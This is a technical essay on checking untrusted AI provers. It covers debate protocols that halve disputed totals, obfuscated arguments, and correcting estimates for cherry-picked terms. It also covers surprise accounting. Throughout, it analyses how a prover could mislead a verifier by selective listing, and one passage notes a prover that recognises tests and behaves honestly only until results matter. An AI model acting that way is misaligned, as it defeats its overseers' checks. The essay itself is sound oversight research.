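A verifier can give the opposing prover a claim to refute by asking for totals instead of individual terms. Suppose a sum has 10,000 terms, each +0.01 or −0.01, with a true total of 0, and the high side claims that the total is +50. The verifier asks the high side for the total of each half of the list. The two numbers must add up to 50, so at least one of them is false. The low side names a false one, and the high side then splits that half the same way. The disputed block shrinks from 5,000 terms to 2,500, then 1,250, and after 14 rounds a single term remains. The verifier computes that term and compares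 it with the high side's claim.

Leaving terms out no longer helps a prover, because every term belongs to a block and the claimed total covers all of them. The low side can always win against a false claim if it knows the true totals, and the high side can always win if it tells the truth. The verifier does 14 additions and computes one term.

The halving also works for longer calculations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe it for a computation of T steps, with one claim that the first half of the steps is correct and another that the second half is. It takes about log₂ T rounds to reach a single step. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum studied a similar model with competing provers in *Refereed Delegation of Computation* (2013), for clients who hand work to servers they don't trust.

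A deep network would need more rounds, but not many more. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the debate would get from the output to the first layer in about 70 rounds, while full covariance propagation takes roughly 67 million steps. The variance of an output neuron's pre-activation is a sum of 256 × 256 = 65,536 products, and 16 halvings narrow it down to one. The covariance in that product depends, by a fixed formula, on the means, variances and covariance of two pre-activations in the layer below. The high side states these numbers, and the low side picks one that is wrong. That number is itself a sum of at most 65,536 products, so the two sides repeat the halving until they reach the first layer.

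If the high side survives, the verifier can be confident that its number matches the result of full covariance propagation. That number can still be a bad estimate of the average activation, since debate doesn't test the Gaussian assumption or supply the higher-order terms that covariance propagation leaves out. But debate greatly reduces the work the verifier must do to require every term up to a given order, so the prover can no longer choose which terms to include.

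Someone still has to do the whole calculation. The low side needs the true totals to know which half to name, and an honest high side needs them to state the halves correctly. This is feasible for covariances in a network of this size, which take 67 million steps, but not for the graph with about 10^17 round trips, where neither side could add up half of the list.

The claims also have to be precise. If the high side overstates the total by 1, it can spread the error over all 10,000 terms. If the low side always follows the half with the larger error, at least 1/16,384 of the error (about 0.00006) is left after 14 rounds, and the verifier has to compute the last term more accurately than that. This is possible if the rules fix every term exactly, but covariances measured from samples would usually be too noisy.

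*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) introduced a form of debate meant for debaters with limited computing power. Earlier theory assumed that debaters could solve any problem they needed to. In doubly-efficient debate, one debater has to write out the full argument in a form a human could judge, instead of expanding only the disputed part. For the sum of 10,000 terms, it would write down every term and every running total. An opponent who repeats the calculation can point to the first line that differs, and the verifier checks only that line.

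Judging a debate can take very little work. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures this work by debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits of the transcript that a judge must inspect to decide correctly, and concludes that even complex tasks need only minimal human judgment. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge may have to answer just one question, but the debaters need much more time, which grows with the size of the full argument. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) calls this infeasible in most cases.

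### When neither side can find the error

A debate over totals breaks down if the low side knows that the claimed total is wrong but can't tell which half contains the error. Barnes described this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem, after it came up in experiments with debate. In her example, x is the product of two primes with hundreds of digits each. A quick test shows that x isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. A debater claims that x is prime, splits the numbers below x into intervals, and says that none of the intervals contains a factor. Both debaters know that some interval does contain a factor, but neither knows which one.

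This is also a debate over a total, in which each number from 2 to x − 1 contributes 1 if it divides x and 0 if it doesn't. The true total is 2, but the dishonest debater claims it is 0, then claims 0 for each half of the range, and so on. An opponent who picks halves at random will almost certainly end at a number that does contribute 0.

The probability of a rare failure has the same form if each possible input contributes 1 when the model fails on it and 0 otherwise. With 256-bit inputs, 256 halvings lead to a single input. An opponent who already knows a failing input can show it to the verifier without a debate. Otherwise, the opponent can only choose halves at random, which amounts to picking a random input. The debate then does no better than sampling, which is poor at finding rare events. Debating the covariance calculation avoids this problem because both sides can compute its totals.

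Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate for cases where nobody can locate the error. Alice makes a claim, and Bob estimates the probability that it is true. In each round, Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q smaller ones. Bob then assigns probabilities to the smaller claims, which also imply a probability for the current claim. Alice gains if this implied probability differs from his earlier one in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction. She then chooses which smaller claim to continue with. In the last round, human judgment replaces Bob's probabilities.

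Bob only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be false, whereas an opponent in the original proposal had to find the false one. Suppose exactly one of q smaller claims is false and neither debater has any idea which. Bob gives each claim a 1/q probability of being false. Alice will most likely continue with a true one, about which Bob is wrong by only 1/q. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, he will be wrong by at most 1/q². Alice's reward depends on the size of Bob's error, so she gains very little by hiding a flaw where she can't find it herself.

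The paper proves that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward low unless she usually answers correctly. Bob's strategy needs more computation than hers by a factor that includes 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims each claim splits into. This is 64 for two smaller claims and about a billion for ten, so each claim has to split into only a few. The proof doesn't give a practical way to find Bob's strategy, because it constructs the strategy using the true answers. Training would have to find this strategy instead.

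An honest Alice is sure to be rewarded only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε. The paper's 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies of a drug support it. If two thirds of the studies support it, at least a sixth of all studies would have to be overturned to change the conclusion. That is a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ is 4. If the conclusion needs all q smaller claims to be true, a single error overturns it, and ρ is q. When Alice has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects her claim even if it is true, because it can't distinguish true claims from false ones that rest on unstable arguments.

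Li and three colleagues, all of whom had worked on prover-estimator debate, simplified the protocol in October 2026. Alice splits her claim into parts and states an answer for each. Bob then calculates ρ for her argument. If ρ exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks one part at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues with that part. If Alice's claim is false, he picks a false part with probability at least 1/ρ, even if he can't tell which parts are false. After d rounds, the chance of catching her is at least 1/ρ^d.

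For example, suppose each claim is a majority vote over 99 parts, and Alice says that two thirds of the parts support the claim. Three rounds of splitting produce 99³, or about 970,000, final claims, but a single debate catches a false conclusion with probability at least 1/64. If Alice instead says that only 50 of the 99 parts support the claim, one false part is enough to overturn it, and Bob can do no better than check all 50.

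This protocol gives stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate for the same class of problems, because its guarantees apply to every question separately instead of on average over many questions. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas in prover-estimator debate Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on the same argument if it can only query human judgment as a black box.

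In a debate over exact totals, both halves have to be right for the whole to be right, so ρ is 2. After 14 rounds, the guaranteed chance of catching a false claim is 1 in 2^14 (16,384). An opponent who can't locate the error would need about as many debates as there are terms, so the verifier could compute the whole sum instead.

This guarantee is for a single false term, and larger exaggerations are easier to catch. In the earlier example of 10,000 terms of ±0.01 with a true total of 0, the high side has to give the wrong sign for at least 2,500 terms to claim a total of +50. If the low side picks each block with probability proportional to its size, the debate ends at a false term at least a quarter of the time. A claim of +1 needs at least 50 false terms, so a single debate catches it with probability at least 1 in 200, and 600 debates catch it about 95% of the time. In a debate over terms,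 by contrast, the high side could reach +50 without stating anything false.

The lower bound may not apply to correlation terms. Li and colleagues note that protocols are much more powerful when they can use the internal workings of the final check, but they think it implausible that a protocol could do this with human judgment. But a correlation term is computed from known weights by a known rule, so the verifier has more than black-box access. A protocol that used the rule might check totals more efficiently, even if no opponent can find the error.

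### Debate over network components

Causal scrubbing, Redwood Research's test for explanations of a network's behaviour, involves choosing components or paths instead of correlation terms. Its developers proposed an adversarial version to handle components that lower performance. Two policies take turns adding to the explanation, one trying to raise the scrubbed network's performance and the other trying to lower it, and each sees what the explanation already contains.

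This version would catch the anomaly that a short explanation misses in the earlier example. Component A contributes +3, N contributes −3, and B contributes another +3 on trusted inputs only. The high side lists A, which matches the model's score of 3. The low side replies with N, which lowers the total to 0, and the high side has to add B to bring it back to 3. The explanation now includes all three components, so the verifier can flag the anomalous input.

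A shorter variant gives the low side a single reply. After an explanation is finished, a critic adds whatever makes it perform worst, and the verifier tests the combination. An explanation that lists only A drops from 3 to 0 when the critic adds N, while one that lists A and B drops from 6 to 3 and matches the model. A proposer who expects the critic therefore includes B from the start. But because the critic always moves last, if it can add as much as it likes, it can lower the score of any explanation that leaves out some of the positive components needed to offset the negative ones.

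Redundant components are a problem for both variants. If a model has a main circuit and a backup that does the same job, adding the backup to an explanation that already lists the main circuit changes nothing. Neither side gains by mentioning the backup, so the debate can end with it left out. The low side can't expose the omission by removing the main circuit, because each side can only add to the explanation. Wang and colleagues' completeness test allows such removals, and removing the right set would reveal the missing backup.

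The result that debate needn't converge is a weaker objection here than it is for an infinite series, because a network has a finite number of components. A debate over the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small can continue until neither side has anything left to add, but one over the 3.9 million connections of CodeLlama-13B would have to stop much earlier. The outcome then depends on how the effects are distributed. If a few dozen components account for most of the effect in each direction, both sides will list them early and the remaining effects will be small, so debate may well capture most of what matters in practice, even without a guarantee that it converges.

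If many weak components oppose a few strong ones, stopping early favours the strong side, as it does in the series of 2s and −1s. The searches may also go wrong. Two policies trained against each other can keep reacting without settling, a known problem in generative adversarial networks, where one network learns to produce fakes and another learns to detect them. The result would also be biased if one policy were worse than the other at finding components, and the verifier would see only that one side had stopped offering them.

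## Revising an estimate for the way its terms were chosen

Without a second prover, a verifier can also revise an estimate to account for how the prover chose its terms. Christiano and colleagues propose this at the end of their appendix on cherry-picking. To get a robust estimate from untrusted arguments, the verifier would need reasonable beliefs about how the prover selected them, and would have to update on that process as well as on the arguments' content. A heuristic estimator as they define it can't do this, because it makes no assumptions about where its arguments come from.

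### One list, three estimates

The earlier sum of 10,000 random terms of ±0.01 can serve as an example, since the appendix doesn't work through one. The total is usually between −1 and +1. If a prover lists 1,000 of the terms, all positive, the estimator returns +10.

Suppose the verifier knows that the prover was looking for positive terms and could list up to 1,000 of them. The sum has about 5,000 positive terms, give or take 50, and the chance that it has fewer than 1,000 is below 1 in 10^1,500. The prover could therefore have filled its list whether the total was high or low, so the list is no evidence about the total, and the estimate should go back to about 0.

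The difference comes from the unlisted terms, which the estimator counts as 0. That is reasonable when nobody has looked at them, but this prover has picked out 1,000 positive terms, leaving about 4,000 positive and 5,000 negative ones. The expected total of the remaining terms is −10, which cancels the listed terms' total of +10.

Other provers could arrive at the same list in other ways. One might have named its 1,000 terms before computing any of them. The unlisted terms then still average 0, and +10 is the right estimate. Another might have examined all 10,000 terms and listed every positive one. Then the other 9,000 are all negative, and the total is exactly −80.

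| How the prover chose its 1,000 positive terms | Expected total of the other 9,000 | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Named them before computing any values | 0 | +10 |
| Looked for positive terms, with room for 1,000 | −10 | 0 |
| Listed every positive term in the sum | −90 | −80 |

An estimator given only the list must return the same number in all three cases, so it is wrong in at least two.

If the signs are random, a prover who lists every positive term will list about 5,000 terms. If the list has 5,030, the estimator returns +50.30. A verifier who knows that the list includes every positive term can infer that the 4,970 omitted terms are negative, subtract 49.70, and get the true total of +0.60. Even the most extreme cherry-picking therefore does no harm if the verifier knows exactly how the prover chose the terms.

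Christiano and colleagues mention a prover who offers the one argument that raises the estimate most. The verifier then has to account for the prover having found nothing stronger. Suppose a sum has 100 terms, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and the prover examines them all and shows the largest. If the largest is +0.30, the other 99 terms must be below 0.30, which hardly restricts them, and the best estimate of the total is +0.26. About one time in ten, the largest is +0.20 or less. If it is +0.20, the limit on the other terms lowers their expected total by 0.55, so the verifier should lower its estimate from 0 to −0.35 even though the prover has shown a positive term.

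The same reasoning applies to the detector with a hundred inputs. A prover who listed 625 pairs with negative covariance made the detector's failure probability look smaller than one in a trillion. But if the verifier believes that the signs of the covariances are random, it expects about 2,475 such pairs, so a prover looking for 625 could always have found them. The estimate of s² therefore returns to 1, and the estimated failure probability to roughly 1 in 3.5 million.

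This correction depends on the verifier's belief about the signs, and it can make an honest estimate worse. In the network of 100 identical copies, every covariance is positive and the true variance of the average is 1. An honest prover who lists 1,000 of the 4,950 pairs raises the estimated variance from 0.01 to 0.21, but a verifier who suspects cherry-picking and assumes random signs would lower it back to 0.01. For trained networks, nobody yet has a reliable default for how many covariances of each sign to expect.

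### What silence can show

In the 1980s, economists studied the case in the last row of the table, using the example of sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do. Suppose the goods have grades from 1 to 10, all equally common, and a seller can show a certificate of the grade at no cost but can't forge one. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would expect the average grade, 5.5, so sellers with grades 6 to 10 would benefit from showing their certificates. That leaves grades 1 to 5, which average 3, so sellers with grades 4 and 5 show theirs too. Sellers with grade 3 then do the same, followed by those with grade 2, so buyers can take silence to mean grade 1.

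Grossman (1981) made this argument in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar conclusion about a salesperson who can leave out facts about a product but can't misstate them. Similarly, a prover can leave out terms but can't change their values. If the verifier treats every unlisted term as negative, a prover who wants a high estimate has a reason to list every positive term, and the estimate is correct.

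Treating every unlisted term as negative also gives the lowest total that the list allows, so the estimate is a proven lower bound, whatever the prover did. If there are N terms of ±0.01 and the list contains k positive ones, the bound is 0.01(2k − N). For N = 10,000, that is +0.60 when k = 5,030 but −80 when k = 1,000. A verifier who knows nothing about the selection can always rely on this bound, but it is of little use until the list is nearly complete.

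Silence is as informative as it is in the sellers' case only if the buyer knows what the seller wants, that the seller has a certificate, and that showing it costs nothing. The second condition is the hardest to meet with correlation terms. Suppose only half of the sellers have certificates, and buyers can't tell which half. Sellers with grades 5 to 10 still show a certificate if they have one. Those with grades 1 to 4 stay silent, because buyers can't distinguish them from sellers without one, and the average grade among all silent sellers is 4.6.

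A prover with limited computing power creates the same doubt about every unlisted term, which may be negative or may be one that the prover never examined. Suppose it examined T terms at random and listed all k positive ones it found. The other T − k terms it examined are negative, and the terms it didn't reach average 0, so

estimate = 0.01k − 0.01(T − k) = 0.01(2k − T)

With 1,000 terms on the list, the estimate is 0 if the prover examined 2,000 terms, +1 if it examined 1,900 and −1 if it examined 2,100. A 5% error in the verifier's belief about the search budget therefore moves the estimate by 1, the typical size of the whole sum. If the verifier knows nothing about the budget, it can only guess from the length of the list that the prover examined about 2,000 terms, give or take 45. Even though every listed term is true, the estimate is then 0 with a standard deviation of 1, just as it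 was before the prover listed anything.

A prover can also exploit a verifier's wrong belief about how many terms the prover can examine. If the verifier thinks the prover examined 2,000 terms but the prover can examine 4,000, the prover will find about 2,000 positive ones. It lists 1,050 of them, and the corrected estimate is +1. An honest search of 2,000 terms finds at least 1,050 positive ones a little over 1% of the time, so the list looks lucky but not impossible.

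The third condition fails when the list's length is limited. A prover with room for only 1,000 terms leaves out thousands of positive ones, so leaving out a term is no longer a sign that it is negative. This is why the second row of the table gives 0 and the third gives −80.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, considered a decision-maker who isn't sophisticated enough to be suspicious, or who doesn't know what the informed party wants. Competition between informed parties can then replace suspicion if, whenever the decision-maker is about to make a mistake, some party wants to correct it and has the evidence to do so. In a debate over terms, the side arguing for a low estimate always wants to correct a high one, but it may need far more turns than it gets.

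An interested prover can still be useful to a verifier who is limited in what they can check. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies a listener who can check only one of two facts that a speaker knows. For example, the facts might be two numbers, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener wants to accept if the numbers add up to at least 1, while the speaker always wants the listener to accept.

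If the listener picks a number to check at random, the other one averages 1/2, so the listener should accept when the number it sees is at least 1/2, and it will be wrong a quarter of the time. If the speaker picks, it will show the larger number. The hidden number then lies between 0 and the one shown and averages half of it, so the listener should accept when the number shown is at least 2/3, and it will be wrong a sixth of the time. If the speaker picks but the listener keeps the threshold at 1/2, it is still wrong a quarter of the time, so the improvement comes entirely from allowing for the speaker's choice.

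### Errors that someone could have predicted

In 2024, Christiano and colleagues proposed that a heuristic estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors, which they call the principle of unpredictable errors. They take it from Bayesian reasoning, in which people revise their probabilities as evidence comes in. A Bayesian reasoner can't predict the direction of its next revision, because if it could, it would have made the revision already.

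The simplest formal version uses G(Y | Π) for the estimate of a quantity Y given a set of arguments Π:

G(Y − G(Y | Π) | Π) = 0

After considering the arguments, the estimator should put its own error at zero. A second property, iterated estimation, compares a set Π with a smaller set Π′ contained in it:

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

Given only the smaller set, the expected value of the estimate from the larger set should equal the current estimate. In the sum of twenty decimal digits, the estimate after the first digit is 90.5. Before the second digit is known, the expected value of the next estimate is also 90.5. A third property, error orthogonality, requires that the estimator's other estimates from the same arguments don't help predict the error either.

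All three properties concern sets of arguments that don't depend on the values of the digits, but a prover chooses its set after looking at the values. The paper doesn't consider this case. Suppose the prover will reveal every digit that is 5 or more. About half of the 20 digits will qualify, with an average of 7, and the estimator will still guess 4.5 for the rest. Before anyone computes a digit, a verifier who knows this rule can predict that the estimate will rise from 90 to about 10 × 7 + 10 × 4.5 = 115, while its own best guess at the true sum is still 90.

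With the actual digits, the nine that the prover reveals add up to 60, and the estimate rises to 109.5. But a verifier that knows the rule can tell that the other eleven digits are between 0 and 4, so it expects them to average 2. Its estimate is 60 + 22 = 82, and the true sum is 78.

The estimator meets the first formal condition throughout. Given the revealed digits, it estimates Y as 109.5, which is also its output, so it estimates its error as 0. Someone who knows how the prover chose the digits would estimate the error as 27.5. The condition rules out only errors that are predictable from the arguments, and those arguments don't include the prover's rule for choosing digits.

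Christiano and colleagues have other objections to these properties. An estimator could satisfy iterated estimation by treating questions about its own output as a special case, without becoming more reasonable on other questions. The properties also involve the estimator's guesses about its own code, which makes them hard to use to find a good estimator.

They therefore tried an objective version, called accuracy. An estimator f is accurate with respect to some predictor X if, over a chosen distribution of quantities Y,

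E[(Y − f(Y)) · X] = 0

This means that adding a multiple of X to the estimate would not reduce its average squared error. Accuracy can detect selection if X describes the prover's behaviour. Suppose that, in the sum of 10,000 terms, the prover has room to list 100 positive terms in some cases and 1,000 in others, and always fills its list. On average, the estimate is too high by 0.01 for each term listed. If X is the length of the list, the verifier should therefore subtract 0.01 times X.

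They rejected accuracy too. They showed that even for a simple problem, the average product of several jointly Gaussian variables, finding an accurate linear combination of two partial sums is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting all the solutions to an arbitrary logic puzzle. They also objected that the choice of distribution is arbitrary. That objection applies twice to a correction for selection, which requires choosing a distribution of provers as well as one of quantities.

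### Who should notice the selection

The 2024 paper names cherry-picking as one of the main obstacles to a reasonable estimator and leaves open whether the estimator itself should handle it. Given an argument that computes all the positive terms of a sum and none of the negative ones, the estimator could simply return the total of the positive terms, or it could be required to detect the cherry-picking. In the first case, Christiano and colleagues would want a separate measure of quality that rates such an argument as poor. They suggest surprise accounting, which penalizes an argument for every computation it presents. They expect this to help people search for better arguments, but not to prevent bad ones from misleading the estimator.

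One reason to have the estimator make this revision is that the terms themselves often show how they were chosen. Suppose a verifier assigns a 99% probability to the prover naming terms without looking at their signs, and 1% to it listing only positive ones. The first kind of prover would produce ten positive terms in a row once in 1,024 times, and the second kind would do it every time. After seeing ten positive terms, the verifier should assign a 91% probability to the second kind.

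An estimator could also apply a fixed test. For example, it might reject any list of k terms in which the positive terms outnumber the negative ones by more than 2√k, which happens in about 2% of random lists. The highest estimate that can pass is then 0.02√k, which is at most +2 for a sum of 10,000 terms. Without the test, the prover could get the estimate up to +50.

But the listed terms may also all be positive because most of the terms in the sum are. In that case the verifier should raise its estimate above the listed total, whereas cherry-picking is a reason to lower it. The listed terms fit both explanations equally well. The fixed test would also reject an honestly chosen list for the network of identical copies, which has no negative covariances to include.

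If the estimator works like a proof verifier, as ARC suggests, its output doesn't depend on who wrote an argument, and a person or another program corrects for selection afterwards. This works well for a plain sum, where whoever makes the correction can add the expected total of the unlisted terms to the estimate. In a deep network, late terms depend on earlier ones, so they would have to guess plausible values for the missing terms, given how the prover selects, and run the estimator again with those values.

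Christiano and colleagues still regard the estimate as a reasonable belief when nobody has cherry-picked the arguments. They also think work on heuristic estimators can clarify how to revise beliefs based on the content of arguments, even if it doesn't address how to take their source into account.

### Rebutting and undercutting

Philosophers who study defeasible reasoning distinguish two ways new information can defeat a conclusion. In an example from Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* (1987), someone sees an object that looks red and concludes that it is red. If a reliable witness then says that the object isn't red, this is a reason for the opposite conclusion, and Pollock calls it a rebutting defeater. If the observer instead learns that red lights are shining on the object, this is no reason to think that it isn't red, because red things also look red in red light, but its appearance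 no longer supports the conclusion. Pollock calls this an undercutting defeater.

A counter-term rebuts the estimate. In the sum of 10,000 terms, each negative term is a reason to expect a lower total but doesn't weaken the support from the 1,000 positive terms, so it takes 1,000 negative terms to bring the estimate from +10 back to 0. Learning that the prover was looking for positive terms and had room for 1,000 of them undercuts the estimate. It removes the support from those terms, which brings the estimate back to 0 in one step without giving any reason to think that the total is negative. If the same prover had filled a list of 2,000, learning how the terms were chosen would still bring the estimate back to 0, whereas rebutting the list would take another 1,000 negative terms.

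Learning how the terms were selected can undercut an estimate and can also support a different one. If the verifier learns that the 1,000 terms are all the positive ones, it has an excellent reason to believe that the total is −80. An undercutting defeater can itself be defeated. If a dated record shows that the prover named its terms before computing them, the estimate of +10 stands again.

Christiano and colleagues want the estimator they describe to abandon an estimate only when an argument both undermines an assumption of independence and suggests another value. It therefore makes no allowance for a purely undercutting defeater, which does only the first. A tracked covariance does both, because it removes the reason for treating two activations as unrelated and gives a number to use instead. Information about how the prover chose its terms gives no number for any particular term, and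 a list of pairs can't express it. So in a debate over terms, if the low side learns that its opponent searched twice as many terms as the verifier believes, it can't include that in its list.

### How much evidence a verifier can use

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap argued in the 1940s that people should base their degree of belief in a hypothesis on all the evidence they have, which is called the requirement of total evidence. Rancourt (2016), in *The More Evidence Heuristic*, defines cherry-picking as violating this requirement by having evidence A and B but believing the hypothesis as strongly as A alone would justify.

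That definition fits the prover, who knows the negative terms and leaves them out, but it doesn't quite fit the verifier, who never had them. The verifier breaches the requirement only if it knows something about how the prover chose its terms and ignores that knowledge, for example by accepting the estimator's output without adjusting it.

Rancourt writes mainly about the habit of assuming that two facts that each support a hypothesis must also support it together. In his example, the members of a club may never cross the Tropic of Capricorn. Shopping at a certain store is good evidence of membership, and so is drinking at a certain bar. But the store and the bar are on opposite sides of the tropic, so anyone who goes to both can't be a member. He proves that the probability of a hypothesis given each fact separately doesn't limit its probability given both, leaving aside probabilities of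 exactly 0 and 1.

He nevertheless defends the habit as safe when the facts are independent or tend to occur together if the hypothesis is true, and are independent or tend not to occur together if it is false. He thinks this covers most everyday evidence. People often can't work out exactly how a large set of facts depend on one another, so a shortcut that usually works is useful. The shortcut becomes risky when a group searches for anything that supports a conclusion it already favours, because members then collect facts that support the conclusion in incompatible ways. His example is climate change deniers who say both that warming has paused and that the sun is causing it.

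The objection that the total evidence requirement is too demanding is especially strong for heuristic estimators. The verifier already has the network's weights and input distribution, which together determine the average activation exactly. If it had to use everything that follows from its evidence, it would have to do the whole calculation, and it wouldn't need a prover. Christiano and colleagues (2024) avoid this by treating a set of arguments as the facts that an observer has actually considered. A weaker requirement would cover only the facts the verifier has considered, but these would include whatever it has learned about the prover.

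Such information is easy to state but can be hard to use. A precise correction depends on the prover's goal, how many terms it examined and when it stops, which are hard for the verifier to judge if the prover has far more computing power.

A rough check takes much less work. One of Rancourt's remedies, taken from research on avoiding bias, is to imagine that the conclusion is false while all the evidence for it is true. The verifier can ask whether the prover could have produced the same list if the total were −1. It could, because the sum would then have 4,950 positive terms, more than enough for a list of 1,000, so the list is no reason to believe that the total is high. For this check, the verifier doesn't need to know the prover's exact budget, only that the prover could examine a few thousand terms.

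The verifier can also learn how a prover selects terms by testing it on sums small enough to compute in full. If the prover's lists consistently give estimates that are too high, the verifier can discount later estimates from that prover. This is inductive reasoning, which Christiano and colleagues distinguish from the deductive reasoning they want to formalise. They contrast their aim with the logical inductor of Garrabrant and colleagues (2016), an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by giving more weight to methods that have predicted well so far. A good record on small sums is weak protection against a prover that can recognise a test and behave honestly until the result matters. The verifier may also never find out whether an estimate was right if it is for the probability of a very rare failure.

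## Rules and costs that restrict which terms are used

Correcting an estimate after the fact requires knowing how the prover searched for its terms. A verifier can avoid this requirement by limiting the prover's choices in advance, either by penalizing each choice or by fixing which terms count. The neuron with 100 inputs is a hard test for both approaches. Its true mean activation is 0.40, but a prover who chooses among its 4,950 input pairs can produce estimates from 0 to 0.69.

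### Surprise accounting

Suppose a circuit outputs 1 on every possible input. Anyone can prove this by checking the inputs one at a time, but Christiano and colleagues consider such a proof a bad explanation, because it replaces one surprising fact with a long list of steps that each happen to work out. They suggested in 2022 that the quality of an explanation π of a fact φ might look something like

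log Ẽ(φ, π) − |π|

where Ẽ(φ, π) is the probability that the estimator gives to φ once it has π, and |π| is the length of π. The score is high if a short explanation makes the fact likely. They thought this exact form was unreasonable, since it treats every step as equally surprising.

In 2024, the Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* developed the idea into a sum measured in bits, where lower is better:

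total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first part counts the explanation's free parameters, or how often something in it works out for no apparent reason. The second part measures how unlikely the fact still is given the explanation.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight TRUE-or-FALSE inputs. Each half of the circuit is a tree of seven AND or OR gates that uses all eight inputs, and a final gate combines the two results. The output is TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

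| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Chance of TRUE on a random input | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.5 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 0.75 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 0.78125 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 1 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output is like a coin flip that came up TRUE, which is one bit of surprise per input. Specifying that the final gate is an OR rather than an AND takes one bit. An OR of two random values is TRUE three quarters of the time, so knowing the gate reduces the surprise to log₂(1/0.75), or 0.415 bits, per input.

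The NOT gates follow a pattern across 15 pairs of matching positions in the two halves. In each of the eight pairs next to the inputs, exactly one position has a NOT gate. In each of the other seven, either both have one or neither does. Specifying this pattern takes 15 bits. The pattern implies that the two halves tend to disagree, with a correlation of −1 next to the inputs that shrinks by half at each layer, to −0.125 at the final gate. Including it reduces the remaining surprise by 15.08 bits, only 0.08 more than it takes to specify.

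The last step is to notice that wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR. This takes seven bits to specify, one for each pair of gates. One half is therefore the negation of the other, so one of them is always TRUE and no surprise remains.

### The price of a chosen list

ARC doesn't apply surprise accounting to lists of covariances, but the number of bits needed to name a list is easy to calculate. There are about 2^4,030 ways to choose 1,250 pairs out of 4,950, so naming the 1,250 negative pairs that bring the neuron's estimate down to 0 takes about 4,030 bits. Naming the 625 negative pairs that make the detector's failure look rarer than one in a trillion takes about 2,700 bits. The full list of pairs takes almost no bits to name, because there is only one such list, and it gives the correct estimate of 0.40.

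A verifier could therefore limit how many bits a prover may use to name terms. With 100 bits, a prover can name about ten pairs and move the estimate by less than 0.002. With 1,000 bits, it can name about 157 pairs and reach any estimate between about 0.37 and 0.42, a much narrower range than 0 to 0.69. The limit barely restricts an honest prover if the important terms follow a simple pattern, as in the network of 100 identical copies, where the prover can just name "all pairs". But if 1,250 scattered pairs matter, an honest prover also needs 4,030 bits to name them.

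Another approach is to require a list of correlation terms to reduce the total surprise, counting the bits needed to specify the list. Suppose the detector doesn't fire on any of a million test inputs. With a failure probability of 1 in 3.5 million per input, this result carries only 0.4 bits of surprise. A list of 625 pairs could save at most those 0.4 bits but takes 2,700 bits to specify, so the rule excludes it.

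The score protects the verifier here only because the silence is an observed fact. Suppose the prover instead claims that the detector will stay silent on the next trillion inputs, when it will fire about 290,000 times. If the verifier treats this claim as a fact to be explained, the mean-field estimate leaves about 414,000 bits of surprise. The list of 625 pairs reduces this to about one bit, so it looks like an excellent explanation of a false claim.

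As Christiano and colleagues expected, surprise accounting can help find good arguments but doesn't protect the estimator, because the score doesn't change the estimate that a given list produces. ARC proposes starting the search with a generic explanation that has adjustable parameters, then tuning them by gradient descent to minimise total surprise while the model itself is training. This search would have a known goal, unlike a prover with a stake in the result.

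### What to charge for

The 2022 score penalizes an argument's length, ARC's version penalizes coincidences or free parameters, and the 2024 paper describes a penalty for each computation. For the neuron, the choice of penalty determines which list of terms looks best.

| Pairs listed | Estimated mean activation | Bits to name the pairs | Bits learned about signs | Covariances computed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
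| None | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,250 negative pairs | 0 | 4,030 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| All 2,475 positive pairs | 0.69 | 4,940 | 2,475 | 2,475 |
| All 4,950 pairs | 0.40 | almost 0 | 4,950 | 4,950 |

The fourth column measures information gain, assuming the verifier thought each sign equally likely. A penalty for naming pairs is far smaller for the full list than for a selective one. The selective list has the smaller penalty if the penalty is for information or computation, so a prover could use that to justify leaving terms out.

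A prover can avoid most of a penalty on the bits used to name terms by describing its list with a rule. The rule "every pair with a positive covariance" takes perhaps a hundred bits instead of 4,940, and the estimate is still 0.69. To apply this rule, the verifier has to compute all 4,950 covariances, including the negative ones it then leaves out. A verifier that uses this penalty should therefore reject any rule that depends on the values of the terms.

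Christiano and colleagues also considered how long a reply to a misleading argument should have to be. If φ is true and π⁻ is any argument against it, they would like there to be a reply π⁺ such that

|π⁺| − log Ẽ(φ, π⁻, π⁺) < |φ| + |π⁻| + δ

where δ is a constant. In other words, the reply's length plus the remaining surprise should be at most slightly more than the combined length of the statement and the misleading argument. Without the term |π⁻|, a long misleading argument could make a short reply impossible. They don't think that this term fully solves the problem of cherry-picking.

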